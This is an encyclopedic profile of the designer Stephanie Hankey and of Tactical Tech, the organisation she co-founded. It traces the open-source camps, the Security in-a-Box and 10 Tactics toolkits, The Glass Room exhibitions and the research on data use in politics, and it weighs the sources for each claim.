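# Stephanie Hankey: from design and digital activism to Tactical Tech

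## How did Hankey come from design to founding Tactical Tech?

Stephanie Hankey is a British designer who works on the social, political and environmental effects of digital technology. In 2003 she and Marek Tuszynski, who had run internet projects in Poland, founded the Tactical Technology Collective (Tactical Tech), a non-profit that has been based in Berlin since 2012. Hankey still co-directs it.

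Tactical Tech began by helping civil society organisations, such as charities, campaigns and human rights groups, with free and open-source software. Documents of the time mostly call these groups NGOs (non-governmental organisations). Anyone may use free and open-source software, inspect and change its code, and pass it on. Licences for proprietary software, such as Microsoft's, forbid most of this, and the software usually costs money.

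Most public accounts of Hankey's career are short biographies, written by her own organisation or printed by a conference, university or funder to introduce her. Some plainly share a text. re:publica's *Stephanie Hankey*, a speaker profile from a Berlin conference on digital society, and transmediale's *Stephanie Hankey*, from a Berlin media art festival, list the same jobs and degree in almost the same words, so their agreement is weak evidence. Other sources for the early years are an interview by the Indian journalist Frederick Noronha, which relies largely on Hankey for its facts, and a few working papers (a funder's strategy draft, camp announcements and a product description). The working papers are more reliable for dates and numbers because nobody wrote them to present her career.

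### Training and first jobs

Hankey took her first degree, in the history of design, at Manchester Metropolitan University. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Stephanie Hankey*, a profile from her time there as a visiting fellow, calls the subject History of Design and Art. Her master's degree is from the Royal College of Art in London. The Oxford profile, FH Potsdam's *Stephanie Hankey* (from a German university where she has taught) and Tactical Tech's *Stephanie Hankey* (2019) give its subject as Computer Related Design, while the two Berlin festival biographies give Information and Interaction Design. Computer Related Design is probably the formal title, since two universities use it and Noronha (2005), in *Building bridges*, wrote that she had studied "computer design". Information and Interaction Design describes the field well, because information design arranges facts so that people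 can use them, and interaction design shapes how people operate a digital product.

Noronha reported that Hankey's graduation project was an information system for journalists working in conflict zones. It is her earliest known work for people who handle information under political risk, the kind of users Tactical Tech later served.

She was also editor-in-chief of a magazine called Pulp, and a creative director and producer for several multimedia companies in London. Ashoka, an international network that supports social entrepreneurs, describes Pulp only as a youth magazine, but it may have been a student magazine. aAh! Magazine's *The legacy of student magazines* recounts the history of PULP, the student union magazine at Hankey's university in Manchester, whose editor held a paid one-year post. The article does not mention Hankey, so the link is likely but unconfirmed.

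Ashoka places Hankey's work for the magazine and the London companies before her study of information and interaction design. The other biographies list the same items without a sequence, and none dates either degree. If Pulp was the Manchester magazine, Ashoka's order makes good sense: a first degree, a year of editing, commercial work in London, then the Royal College. But that is a lot to fit in by 1998, the year from which both Ashoka and re:publica count her work on technology and activism. Noronha gave her age as 31 in February 2005, so she was 24 or 25 for most of 1998 and may well have still been a student when that work began. At some point she also earned a certificate in campaigning and lobbying from the NCVO, the umbrella body for English charities.

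According to Ashoka, Hankey left commercial work for a job at a foundation because she questioned whether anything she was making helped digital technology serve a social purpose. Ashoka says that only businesses were exploring what the technology could do at the time.

### The Open Society Institute

The foundation was the Open Society Institute, through which the financier George Soros funded civil society, at first mainly in formerly communist countries. According to her biographies, Hankey helped establish its Technology Support for Civil Society programme. *Stephanie Hankey*, from the Austrian festival Elevate, instead describes her job as developing and supporting early digital campaigning.

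In the Open Society Institute's *Information Program* (2001), a strategy draft for the board dated 7 March, author Darius Cuplinskas thanks Hankey and three other colleagues at the programme for their input. She was therefore working there by then and had some input into the strategy. The draft does not mention "Technology Support for Civil Society" by name, but one of its five components, "Civic Networking and ICT Support", fits the description closely (ICT stands for information and communications technology).

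Through that component, the Institute wanted to build five or six regional networks a year around issues such as women's rights and the situation of the Roma. It also wanted to train local people to advise non-profits on technology, starting in one cluster of three to five countries each year, and to publish guides and courses. The Institute reasoned that computers and internet connections achieve little unless an organisation also changes how it works and trains its staff. Small NGOs in the region, unlike companies, could not hire consultants to help with this. The component's budget for 2001 was only half a million dollars out of eight million.

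In Kosovo, such money paid for nine months of support to help a network of thirty-two community women's groups work together and lobby more effectively, as Crawford (2002) reported in *Kosovo Women's Network*. The funding came from the "ICTs for Civil Society" programme at the Institute's Budapest office. Another form of support was the eRider, a technology adviser who works with many non-profits instead of just one. Open Society Foundations' *eRider Starter Kit* announces a manual on the model. Tactical Tech produced the manual with the Institute's funding, drawing on work with 400 organisations.

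Ashoka says Hankey spent five years seeing at first hand how civil society groups struggled with technology, found that no field existed to support them, and so founded Tactical Tech. Five years fits the span from 1998 to 2003. But the claim that no such field existed is too strong. In its 2001 draft, the Open Society Institute already listed several organisations that gave non-profits technical help, and called one of them, the Association for Progressive Communications, a global leader. Hankey told Noronha that the association was perhaps the only other group doing similar work. She described a narrower gap to him, saying that nobody was looking specifically at open-source software for NGOs in developing countries or connecting the people who worked on it across regions.

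There was also an institutional push, which the biographies omit. Under the same draft, the Institute would stop running programmes itself and build up outside specialists to deliver them. It would close or refocus each component after two to four years. Two years after the draft, two people from the programme set up an outside specialist of this kind, and the Institute funded it.

### The founding in Amsterdam

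Tuszynski had also worked on the Technology Support programme, as Hankey told Noronha. transmediale's *Marek Tuszynski* says that he had helped advocates use technology since 1995, directed the internet programme of the Stefan Batory Foundation in Warsaw, and advised funding agencies on information and communication projects in Central Asia. Tactical Tech's *Marek Tuszynski* (2023) adds that his work in Poland covered internet development for education, medicine and marginalised communities. It also says that he co-founded The Second Hand Bank, which worked on reusing electronics, and a network documenting contemporary art in post-communist countries. Hankey therefore brought training in how people use information, while Tuszynski brought years of experience getting institutions online and contacts in the regions where they would first recruit. Ashoka, which counts Hankey among its fellows,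 describes her as founding the organisation alone, but Tactical Tech credits both.

They started in a former hairdresser's salon in Amsterdam, according to Tactical Tech's *Timeline*, a history the organisation compiled after its twentieth anniversary. By early 2005 Hankey had moved to Brighton, and the group was working in Poland and Britain but was still registered in the Netherlands. It also earned money by advising the Soros foundation on about twenty projects.

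### Summer Source

They first organised Summer Source, a camp co-hosted by the Multimedia Institute of Zagreb. It took place on the Croatian island of Vis from 29 August to 6 September 2003, including travel days. In *Summer Source Camp*, an announcement posted to an art mailing list, László (2003) described the problem the camp was meant to solve. Many non-profits had heard the arguments for open-source software, yet most still used Microsoft products. They lacked practical information, and the people who installed software for them did not know the people who wrote it.

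Hankey thought that activists needed to learn about technology and that programmers also needed to learn what activists needed. She later illustrated the second point to Noronha with a story about a gifted 19-year-old hacker who wants to build a system for human rights activists but has no idea what they need, because he has never met one.

The organisers therefore designed the camp for two groups. "Implementers" were consultants, support staff and others who chose and installed technology for NGOs, and "developers" wrote the software. The call for participants, which Lentz (2003, *Software Camp for NGOs*) forwarded to a list of internet researchers, gives each group its own track. Implementers would practise choosing tools, setting up networks and installing versions of Linux, the best-known free operating system. Developers would discuss how to fund a project, work in scattered teams and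 design with users in mind. Both groups would then join long shared sessions and a "flea market" where people showed their projects. By the end, an implementer should have been able to equip a small office entirely with open-source software, and should have known whom to call when it broke.

Participants stayed in barracks and paid a fee of 150 euros, with subsidies for those who could not pay. The organisers promised, "You will do, not just debate". They had taken this approach from the organisation Aspiration, whose Allen Gunn led the sessions at nearly all the camps. In Tactical Tech's *Acknowledgements*, signed "Stephanie and Marek", the two founders thank Gunn above all for believing in a camp rather than a conference.

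According to the call, the camp was planned for sixty people, but more came. Tactical Tech's timeline lists 80 participants and facilitators from 34 countries, while a product description it wrote in 2004 gives over 90 people from 35 countries. The 2004 figure was written closer to the event, and the difference may only be organisers and guests. Hankey told Noronha that the camp had gone far better than they expected.

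It also relied heavily on her former employer, the Institute. Hankey and Tuszynski had left its staff but were still effectively part of its network. The Institute's Information Program paid for Summer Source, the Croatian partner had begun as a spin-off of the Institute's Croatian branch, and the Institute had helped set up Aspiration.

### Africa and Asia

One of the facilitators, Kwindla Kramer, chief technology officer of the news site allAfrica.com, proposed holding a similar camp in Africa. Hankey and Tuszynski agreed on condition that they had an African partner, and found one in SchoolNet Namibia, which was bringing open-source software to the country's students. Africa Source met in Namibia in March 2004 with 50 to 60 participants. It was smaller than the later Asian camp partly because, as Hankey admitted to Noronha, they did not know who the African facilitators were. African developers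 had been contacting people in Europe and the United States but not one another. Finding facilitators became one purpose of the camp, and some of them, such as Wire Lunghabo James of Uganda, later helped at Asia Source, an eight-day workshop for nearly 100 people in Bangalore in early 2005.

Two larger camps followed, in Uganda in 2006 and in Sukabumi, Indonesia, in 2007, each with 130 participants by Tactical Tech's count. The same timeline refers to seven camps in Asia and Africa between 2003 and 2009 but lists only these four and the Croatian one. Attendance at the five adds up to roughly 500, close to the "more then 500 names" in the founders' acknowledgements. Tactical Tech stopped running the camps itself and published its method for others, from the site plan to the thank-you notes. It has since written that the camps drove the uptake of open-source software among non-profits, but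 does not say how many organisations switched.

Hankey told Noronha that switching was hard because NGOs had nobody nearby to support the software, its enthusiasts were poor at explaining it, and many groups saw no reason to want it. Piracy made things worse, since a copied Microsoft program also cost nothing. It was easier to argue for switching where the authorities enforced licences. In Bulgaria, after the government made a deal with Microsoft and began to crack down, a local group calculated that buying licences for everyone in the NGO sector would cost two million dollars.

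### The first NGO-in-a-box

The camps also produced Tactical Tech's first toolkit, NGO-in-a-box, more or less by improvisation. On Vis the organisers set up what Tactical Tech called a small factory of CD burners. Participants said what they needed, and each took home a cardboard box of discs with an explanation. The discs held versions of Linux, programs that participants had brought with them, security software, and guides written during the week. Discs made sense because large downloads were slow or impossible in many of the participants' countries, and the software on sale locally was often out of date. People also trusted the selection because colleagues at the camp had already used everything in it. At Africa Source the developers reviewed and adapted the contents for a second version.

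Later catalogues make the date of this beginning unclear. Tactical Tech's timeline lists under 2003 an NGO-in-a-box made with Women'sNet, a South African organisation for gender equality. *BASE*, Tactical Tech's archive entry for that edition, is also dated 2003, but according to its description, the physical box was due by August 2007. The edition also included Ubuntu, a version of Linux first released in 2004, so it cannot be the box from Vis. It was a more finished product, for which an editorial team from six countries tested office programs, accounting tools and anti-virus software.

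By 2005 Hankey was describing the box more in terms of information design than software. She told Noronha that one had to look at how an NGO collects, stores, shares, secures and analyses information, and how it makes that information understandable to others. Technology was one part of that cycle, she said, and starting with it would lose many NGO people, "because it terrifies them". Tactical Tech had already asked in 2004 whether future boxes could serve particular tasks such as security, advocacy and campaigning. The security edition came out the following year.

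## What did she and Tuszynski build for activists?

### Security in-a-Box

The 2005 security edition of NGO-in-a-box used the same format as the box from Vis but covered digital security, which means protecting people's devices, accounts and communications from surveillance, theft or attack. Tactical Tech made it with Front Line (now Front Line Defenders), which supports human rights defenders, people who often risk arrest or violence by working for the rights of others. By Tactical Tech's count, more than 2,000 copies went out to over 45 countries.

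In 2009 the partners published a successor, Security in-a-Box. Tactical Tech's *Security in-a-box* describes a toolkit with three sections: a how-to booklet covering eleven areas, such as keeping out malware and protecting sensitive files; a set of hands-on guides, each covering one program; and a section on smartphones. The booklet explains why something might go wrong (a password changes mysteriously, or a contact receives a forged email) and what the reader can do about it. The matching hands-on guide then explains how to install and configure the program.

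Each topic opens with a story about a user. sgwatchdog's *Tools and tactics for your digital* (2010), a blog post recommending the toolkit, quotes one about Assani, an activist in a French-speaking African country. His two teenage children see the state of his computer and offer to teach him to look after it. He likes the idea of open-source software but does not know whether it would make him more or less secure, so he asks them. Many real users would have had the same question, since, according to Tactical Tech's *Security in-a-box toolkit*, they worked on old operating systems with pirated programs and a lot of viruses.

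Tactical Tech printed the toolkit in five languages and by 2015 offered it online in nine. In 2013 it began publishing versions for particular communities, written with their members. The first was for LGBTI people in the Middle East and North Africa, the second for LGBTI people in sub-Saharan Africa, and the third for environmental rights defenders in the same region.

Alongside the toolkit, Tactical Tech ran training that ranged from short "flash trainings" at large advocacy conferences to intensive four-day workshops. Beginners could also watch a series of short animations about a robot called Ono. In her Tactical Tech essay *Reflecting on ten years of practice*, Hankey writes that by 2013 the organisation was training an average of 1,500 human rights defenders a year and turning away about 40% of requests.

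Those numbers make one of Tactical Tech's reach figures look wrong. Its timeline gives the same figure, "over 800 NGO members" trained, for both the 2005 toolkit and the 2009 one. At 1,500 people a year, the later programme would have passed 800 within months. The figure probably belongs to the 2005 edition and was copied into the later entry.

Ashoka makes a bigger claim, citing two independent evaluations, from 2012 and 2013, as confirming that every organisation providing training in the sector used Security in-a-Box, so that its real reach was much higher than direct tracking could capture. Ashoka does not name the evaluators or describe their method, and "every organisation" is hard to establish in a field made up largely of informal networks. Most trainers plausibly used the toolkit, but that would only show that they valued it, not whether the people they taught became safer.

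### Information activism and 10 Tactics

Tactical Tech's other main line of work was information activism, its term for campaigning that uses information, design and digital tools to change an issue. Stein, Notley and Davis explain in *Transnational Networking and Capacity Building for Communication Activism* that Tactical Tech put the word "information" first to convey that a group with hardly any access to technology could still use information well. Earlier guides, including a 2008 booklet on using maps in advocacy, had covered parts of the subject.

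In 2009 the organisation held its first Info-Activism Camp, in Bangalore, for about 130 advocates. It applied the participatory approach of the Source Camps to campaigning. Hankey told Global Voices (2009), an international network of bloggers, that the organisers knew the participants' experiences could teach others, so they decided to document them throughout the camp. The result was *10 Tactics for Turning Information into Action*, a film of about 50 minutes with a set of cards.

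Thirty-five of the participants gave interviews on camera, and the project's leader, Tanya Notley, grouped their stories by tactic and wrote a script around them. The whole project cost only about 30,000 euros, including the first 2,000 printed packages. Hankey's documented role was deciding to film and explaining the project publicly.

Some of the ten tactics are ways to present a message, by making it visual, telling personal stories or being funny. Others are ways to gather and use evidence, such as recording abuses as a witness, working with complex data, pooling what many people know, and investigating to expose wrongdoing. The rest advise campaigners to mobilise supporters, keep their contacts in order and give the public a way to ask questions. None of the ten names a technology. Each card pairs its tactic with a case study and advice on planning. The stories come from 24 countries.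 Tactical Tech's *10 Tactics for turning information into action* highlights a few, including karaoke videos on YouTube about the rights of sex workers in Cambodia and Noha Atef's blog about torture in Egypt, which Tactical Tech credits with the release of an illegally detained prisoner.

The film features the Pink Chaddi Campaign, which protested against the violent repression of women in India (*chaddi* is Hindi for underwear). The campaign gathered supporters through a Facebook group, which was free and fast, and the underwear made it funny enough for the press to notice. Midway through the campaign, Facebook removed the group's page and for several months did not respond to requests to restore it. The film uses the campaign both as an example of mobilising people and as a warning about relying on a company's platform.

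Beran Djemal, who worked at a community media centre in the buffer zone that divides Cyprus, showed the film there. After one screening, feminist activists from the north of the island borrowed the Indian campaign's method and joke for a demonstration against sex slavery. They advertised it with pictures of women's underwear on flyers and billboards and with their own Facebook page. Stein and colleagues got this account from Djemal and do not report how many people came to the demonstration or what it led to.

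The film also covers activists who limited their use of a tool. LGBT advocates in Lebanon advertised their website on Facebook but did not build their network there, because joining the group would have revealed members' sexual orientation. The community versions of Security in-a-Box later addressed such dangers.

Tactical Tech usually reports that the film was available in 25 languages and had more than 200 screenings in over 60 countries. Stein and colleagues, who had access to the internal data, report 220 screenings in 65 countries by June 2011 and more than 5,000 physical copies sent to 86 countries. The screening figures agree because both rely on what people who held screenings reported to Tactical Tech. The real number may well be higher, since the licence let anyone copy and adapt the film. A Mexican NGO made its own version of the toolkit and, according to Ashoka, used it to train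 more than 2,000 NGOs and activists in Latin America. The film was also translated in Burma, and Tactical Tech (2011) announced that the broadcaster Democratic Voice of Burma planned to show all of it in weekly instalments.

Less is known about what viewers did afterwards. Tactical Tech sent a survey to about a thousand people, and 96 answered. Of these, 54 had already used the materials in their work and 38 planned to. That is a good result, but the roughly nine hundred who did not reply were probably less enthusiastic. Respondents most often named lack of time and money as obstacles, ahead of lack of technical experience. Some wanted examples from their own region, and one said that telling people what is available was only the first level, and that helping an organisation adopt it was harder. The film had no Turkish version, so Djemal had to translate it live at some screenings, and his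 audiences could not pass it on. Notley was also one of the study's three authors, and the study is explicitly not an evaluation.

The book *Visualising Information for Advocacy* followed in 2013. It advises campaigners on presenting evidence to influence an issue, and according to Ashoka it draws on more than 500 cases of data visualisation and over 40 workshops. This was the project closest to Hankey's training in information design. Tactical Tech wrote on its website at the time that she was working on a book about "visual political representation", probably this one. The organisation had already tried the approach in 2010, when it trained and mentored 45 women's rights activists from seven Arab countries to develop visual campaigns.

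### Personal data and investigation

Me and My Shadow was a website about the traces people leave when they use the internet and mobile phones. It was for everyone, whereas Tactical Tech had previously written mostly for people who knew they were at risk. Tactical Tech's *Me & my shadow website* calls it the organisation's first project solely about privacy and dates it from 2011 to 2018, but the timeline puts its launch in 2012.

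In *Who owns your data?* (Sinico, 2013), Hankey told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that people who learn about their data traces tend either not to care or to panic. The site tried to help them distinguish what is annoying from what is dangerous. It is annoying to book a flight and then see advertisements for hotels at the destination, but it is risky to photograph a political event if the picture's hidden data reveals where the photographer was standing. She added that the same setting can endanger a journalist and make it easy for somebody's mother to upload a family photograph. The site therefore had to help people judge their own situation instead of giving everyone a single list of correct settings.

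The site won Deutsche Welle's Bobs award for the most creative and original online activism in 2013. One juror, Georgia Popplewell, praised it for making people evaluate what they do online. She was managing director of Global Voices, which had helped launch *10 Tactics*, so she probably knew Tactical Tech's work already. In 2015 the organisation added Trackography, an interactive map showing which companies track people as they read the news online and which countries the readers' data passes through.

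Exposing the Invisible, launched in 2013, took up the last of the ten tactics, investigate and expose. It began with three films about citizens who carry out their own investigations, seven shorter videos and a collection of resources. Tactical Tech had long taught campaigners how to present evidence, and now it also taught them how to find it and protect themselves while doing so. In 2012, Tactical Tech had worked with a land rights coalition to develop a related project, the Land Matrix, a public database of land deals. It received an honourable mention in 2013 at the Prix Ars Electronica, an Austrian award for digital art and culture.

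The 2013 camp reflected the same shift. Tactical Tech's timeline lists an Info-Activism Camp in Italy with 135 advocates from 45 countries. Ashoka describes an "Evidence and Influence" camp in July 2013 with 120 people from over 40 countries who worked on open data, investigation and campaigning. These are almost certainly the same event.

### Running the organisation

For its first nine years, Tactical Tech had informal offices in places as far apart as Amman, Brighton and Bangalore, but no real headquarters. It settled permanently in Berlin in 2012.

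Ashoka's profile dates from about the summer of 2013, since it describes the July camp in the past tense and a September release in the future. Tactical Tech then had a budget of about 1.4 million euros and a team of 30, including consultants and interns, in Berlin, Bangalore and elsewhere. The claim, repeated online, that it had a staff of two in 2014 is not credible, because it had been training 1,500 people a year. The figure probably comes from mistaking the two founders for the whole team.

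Most of Tactical Tech's money came from grants. In 2010 the founders set up Tactical Studios, an agency that did paid work for campaigners, partly to bring in other income and partly to give staff experience of real campaigns. It offered workshops, design and advice on digital security. Its clients in 2012 included Transparency International, Oxfam and World Vision. Hankey and Tuszynski are each described as a co-founder of the agency in their biographies.

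For much of the period up to 2015, Hankey led Tactical Tech while Tuszynski led its creative work. A press release about *10 Tactics*, carried by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), calls her executive director, as did Deutsche Welle in May 2013. Tactical Tech's website listed Tuszynski as creative director at that time. His later biography confirms that he held that post before becoming executive director, but doesn't give the date of the change. Tactical Tech's *Our team* page now lists both founders as executive directors. The joint directorship came later, by 2023 at the latest if his title in that year's timeline entry meant the same as it does now.

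### Hankey's case against relying on tools

Ashoka attributes to Hankey an argument that runs through all of these projects: data and technology do not create social change by themselves, and it is a myth that making more information available will change an issue. A group should first decide what it wants to achieve and in what circumstances, and only then whether a digital tool would help. Otherwise it may waste money or expose its own people to risk.

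Hankey applied the argument to her own field in a journal article with Ó Clunaigh, *Rethinking Risk and Security of Human Rights Defenders in the Digital Age* (2013), which warns against fighting problems created by technology with technology alone. In Syria, the authorities reportedly forced arrested activists to hand over their Facebook and Skype passwords, and caught many others through the contacts they found. Security software is little help in that situation, and keeping less information in those accounts would have helped more. Encryption can even make matters worse, because officials monitoring a network can see that somebody is using it and may take an interest in that person.

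The article also draws on interviews with eleven experienced trainers. They described defenders who had no time to learn, felt overwhelmed by technical detail, or had concluded that the authorities would get them anyway. Other defenders had their own methods. Some published their names and activities so that an arrest would cause a scandal. Some deleted sensitive files in the ordinary way before a journey and recovered them on arrival, a simple method, but anyone who seized the device could also recover the files. Hankey and Ó Clunaigh call these examples only sketches. They wanted training to address physical danger, stress and digital risks together, and in 2014 Tactical Tech published *Holistic Security*, a manual that did this.

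If Hankey is right, most of Tactical Tech's reach figures are weak evidence of its success. Counts of copies, screenings and people trained only show how many people received the tools and ideas. A group could watch *10 Tactics*, enjoy it and carry on as before. In her essay on ten years of practice, Hankey writes that feedback on the training was extremely positive and demand kept rising, yet the organisation was "increasingly dissatisfied" with how few of the techniques people adopted afterwards.

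Tactical Tech therefore spent 18 months studying the problem, and its *Executive Summary* reports the results of two studies from 2014 and 2015. For the first, researchers drew on interviews, discussions and training with 60 people doing human rights work. They trained three groups in three countries and surveyed them two and four months later. People kept using tools they could use on their own, such as the password manager KeePass. Secure communication was harder to keep up because everybody in a network has to use the same program, and usually only a few of them had attended the training. Language was another obstacle, because the trainers had to teach in English and some local languages had no exact word for "encryption" or "surveillance".

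For the second study, a researcher interviewed 23 trainers. Nearly all said they rarely or never taught a whole organisation or network together, though they wanted to. They also distrusted end-of-course questionnaires, because grateful participants give high marks. This makes the "extremely positive" feedback much less useful as evidence. These were small studies of Tactical Tech's own field, and many of the trainers had ties to the organisation. But the findings were unflattering to an organisation that ran such training, which makes them easier to believe than the reach figures.

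Hankey concluded that one-off courses for individuals rarely work and that people need to learn security within their own communities, with follow-up. Tactical Tech also decided to offer people at high risk a more thorough curriculum and, separately, to teach a much broader audience to manage their social media profiles and personal data.

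## Why did she turn to exhibitions and public debate about data?

From 2016, Tactical Tech tried to reach this broader audience mainly through exhibitions. It still made materials for activists and investigators, but its best-known work was now aimed at passers-by.

In Factory Berlin's *Tactical Tech* (2016), an interview with both founders, Hankey said she wanted to make the subject of data tangible, so that people could try things out and talk about them. Many people understand that companies learn about them from their data, she said, but think this matters only for others because they themselves have "nothing to hide". Others are interested but don't know what they could do. Tuszynski said in WNYC's *There's No Escaping Big Data in 'The Glass Room'*, a New York public radio report, that people "immediately withdraw" at the mention of privacy, security or surveillance because they find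 these topics boring or too technical. Alistair Alexander, who led The Glass Room project, says Tactical Tech had seen many public campaigns on data and surveillance struggle to make an impact.

### Nervous Systems

The first large exhibition was "Nervous Systems: Quantified Life and the Social Question", which ran from 11 March to 9 May 2016 at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, a Berlin arts centre. Hankey and Tuszynski curated it with Anselm Franke, the centre's head curator. The exhibition had over 30 works on how institutions measure people and use the results, according to Haus der Kulturen der Welt's *Nervous Systems* (2016). In one, a film by Julien Prévieux, ballet dancers perform a history of tracking human movement, from time-saving studies of factory workers to the "activity-based intelligence" of the war on terror.

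The exhibition ended in the White Room, Tactical Tech's own contribution, which looked like an Apple Store. Kunstkritikk's *Life as Data*, a review in a Nordic art journal, describes assistants dressed in white who introduced visitors to the goods. These included Tactical Tech's Trackography map, an iris scanner for identifying refugees and a remote-controlled contraceptive chip.

Tactical Tech counts nearly 10,000 visitors to the show, while Hankey told Factory Berlin that it drew more than 10,000 in nine weeks. Reviewers admired its ambition, but many found it exhausting. Flash Art's *Nervous Systems Haus der Kulturen der Welt / Berlin* (2016) praised the curators for finding a vocabulary for such a complex subject. Kunstkritikk complained that there were too many curiosities, that too many works were shown only in fragments, and that their soundtracks ran together on the open steel grid.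 Trojanska, in *Wir sind die Roboter*, also warned that some visitors would feel overwhelmed, though she valued the way the show raised difficult questions without answering them. Furtherfield (2016) called for more feminist criticism of measurement, for example of how it is used to police women's reproduction, a topic covered by a talk in the supporting programme.

Whether or not the founders took the reviews to heart, their next exhibition dropped most of the history and kept the shop.

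### The Glass Room

The Glass Room opened in New York just after Thanksgiving 2016, in a gallery on Mulberry Street, in a busy shopping district. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, presented it, and Hankey and Tuszynski curated it. Tactical Tech's press release, *The Glass Room* (2016), gives the dates as 29 November to 14 December 2016, and Data & Society's *Go to The Glass Room*, written while it was open, notes an extension to 18 December. Tactical Tech's timeline wrongly lists the event under 2017, beside a photograph credited to 2016.

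Visitors found what looked like new gadgets on clean white tables, but nothing was for sale. One exhibit was a model of Mark Zuckerberg's house. According to Data & Society, the Facebook head had declared the age of privacy over, then bought the four houses around his own a few years later. The model counters the "nothing to hide" argument without explaining any technology, by showing that even someone who profits from other people sharing their information wanted privacy at home.

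Another table, called "Big Mama", dealt with governments that track people for their own good, in projects from national identity schemes to refugee aid. At the San Francisco edition, an exhibit called MegaPixels used facial recognition to check whether a visitor's face was among the millions of pictures that developers had used to train such systems.

Staff at the "Data Detox Bar" gave advice and ran free workshops with titles such as "DeGooglize your Life". They were called Ingeniuses, a play on Apple's "Geniuses". Tactical Tech recruited them locally, and many knew nothing about privacy before a four-day training camp. Alexander thinks they were perhaps the most important part of the project, because visitors always had somebody to talk to.

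Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room New York* reports nearly 10,000 visitors, far more than the organisers' target of 3,000, along with 43 workshops and 75 other events. The London edition, on Charing Cross Road in October and November 2017, drew nearly 19,000 people in 19 days, including over 1,800 on a single Saturday, according to Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room London*. In 2019 the exhibition ran in San Francisco from 16 October to 3 November, in a 28,000-square-foot former shop. According to Tactical Tech's *The Glass Room San Francisco* (2019), it drew over 20,000 visitors, and the organisers chose the home of the big technology companies partly to reach the people who make the products.

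Alexander claims over 40,000 visitors for New York and London together, but the official counts add up to about 29,000. Adding the White Room in Berlin brings the total to roughly 39,000, so he probably included it.

Visitors in New York and London filled in more than 840 feedback cards. One wanted to "cleanse my online life and move away from Google", another felt "healthily paranoid", and an eight-year-old wanted to study technology and data. Alexander reports that many people stayed for an hour or more and that many returned with friends or family. This is good evidence that the shop held people's attention, which the founders had set out to do. But the cards came from only about 3% of visitors and recorded how they felt as they left. Tactical Tech already knew from its training courses that people could leave enthusiastic and change little afterwards. We can't tell from a visitor count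 how many people changed a setting or left a service, or how many went back to their old habits within a week.

The format was also expensive. Alexander writes that a small non-profit could not have paid for prime retail space and billboards without help. Mozilla had the money and, he says, left Tactical Tech free to develop the idea. Mozilla also had an interest in the message, since it promotes its Firefox browser as a more private choice than Google's. In its credits for New York, Tactical Tech also thanks the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, which Hankey's former employer was part of.

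### The portable versions and the Data Detox Kit

In 2017 Tactical Tech tested a cheaper version, with cardboard models of some exhibits and a set of posters, at about ten events in Europe. In 2018 a portable edition about internet-connected household devices went to 94 locations. Later editions covered misinformation, and hosts could print them or show them outdoors. A librarian brought a portable set to Tufts University, and Ginn Library's *Glass Room Exhibit Critically Examines Surveillance Culture* describes posters about the companies behind everyday technologies, a colour-by-number display and a kit to take home.

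Tactical Tech now counts more than 600,000 visitors at 700 exhibitions, events and workshops in 73 countries. The four big city shows drew only about a tenth of these visitors, so most came through libraries, schools and festivals, where people may discuss a poster display for an hour or only glance at it.

The take-home kit was the Data Detox Kit, a guide to reducing one's data traces over eight days. It addressed the second complaint Hankey had described, from people who were interested but did not know what to do. Visitors to the New York shop could already pick one up in 2016, although the timeline puts its origins in 2017. The web version launched in November 2017 and had over 100,000 visitors in three months. In 2018 Tactical Tech added advice on security and well-being and a cheap printable edition in nine languages. Tactical Tech says the kit reached more than 150,000 people that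 year, but does not say how many finished the eight days.

### The influence industry

While the exhibitions dealt with data in everyday life, Tactical Tech was also studying its use in elections. It used the term "influence industry" for companies that sell ways to persuade voters using personal data. Some supply data about people. Others help campaigns divide voters into small groups and send each group a different message, or target people by their phones' location.

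Tactical Tech says it exposed this trade half a year before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when journalists revealed that a political consultancy had obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. While the scandal drew attention to one company, Tactical Tech and partners in other countries investigated the rest of the market, commissioning country studies, and by 2018 had identified over 300 organisations. By 2023 its public database, the Influence Industry Explorer, covered more than 500 companies, over 70 political parties that benefited and over 50 kinds of service. The increase does not measure how fast the industry grew, because researchers who keep looking will also find companies that already existed. Listing the companies also does not show that their methods change votes.

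Hankey's clearest contribution to this work was a report she wrote with Julianne Kerr Morrison and Ravi Naik for The Constitution Society, a British educational foundation. According to Tactical Tech's *Does the Use of Data Threaten Our Democracy?*, the report covers the history of political advertising, the trade in personal data and the gaps in regulation. Hankey and her co-authors presented it at the House of Lords in July 2018. A larger team produced the database and the country studies.

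### Efficiency and Madness

Hankey explained the thinking behind these projects most fully in *Efficiency and Madness*, an essay she wrote with Tuszynski. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, commissioned it and published it in November 2017. The essay is about the technofix, a technology offered as the solution to a social, political or environmental problem. Critics usually use the word as an insult, for a quick patch on a deeper problem. Hankey and Tuszynski (2017) use it neutrally, because they think people both want such technologies and don't want them. For example, farmers would like to predict their yields without losing control of their business, and carers would like to keep old people safe without watching them all day.

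They begin with an old belief that any problem can be managed with enough information. In the early 1970s Chile's president, Salvador Allende, commissioned a control room where ministers could follow the whole economy on screens. They argue that phones and sensors have since become cheap, people have grown used to them, and companies have found a way to make money from the data.

A single piece of data may be worthless, but combined with millions of others it shows patterns that somebody can sell or act on. A company therefore needs a service so useful that people will keep supplying data. One example is Clue, an app for tracking menstruation. A woman enters details about her sleep, medication and sex life, and gets a forecast of her cycle. The company gets a large dataset on menstruation by age, place and lifestyle, which researchers could hardly have collected before, partly because ethics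 reviews would have restricted them.

They conclude from this that privacy is an "outdated and barely relevant" concept. Privacy rules usually depend on whether a person agreed to hand over her data, but the data may also reveal something about people who did not agree. For instance, details of a woman's fertility treatment imply something about her partner's fertility. And once a company has merged her records with other people's, she may not recognise the result as hers, even if she is allowed to see it.

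The essay is also good on "issue-blindness", its term for overlooking one issue while working on another. Some lenders in Africa and Asia assess people without bank accounts by their online activity, including their Facebook profiles. This can give credit to people whom banks ignore. But somebody whose friends have bad debts may be refused, and somebody who needs a loan may stop posting political opinions. The designers were thinking about poverty and overlooked free speech. Hankey and Tuszynski find the same fault in their own sector, where environmentalists may welcome a smart home because it saves energy, while civil liberties groups worry about its sensors.

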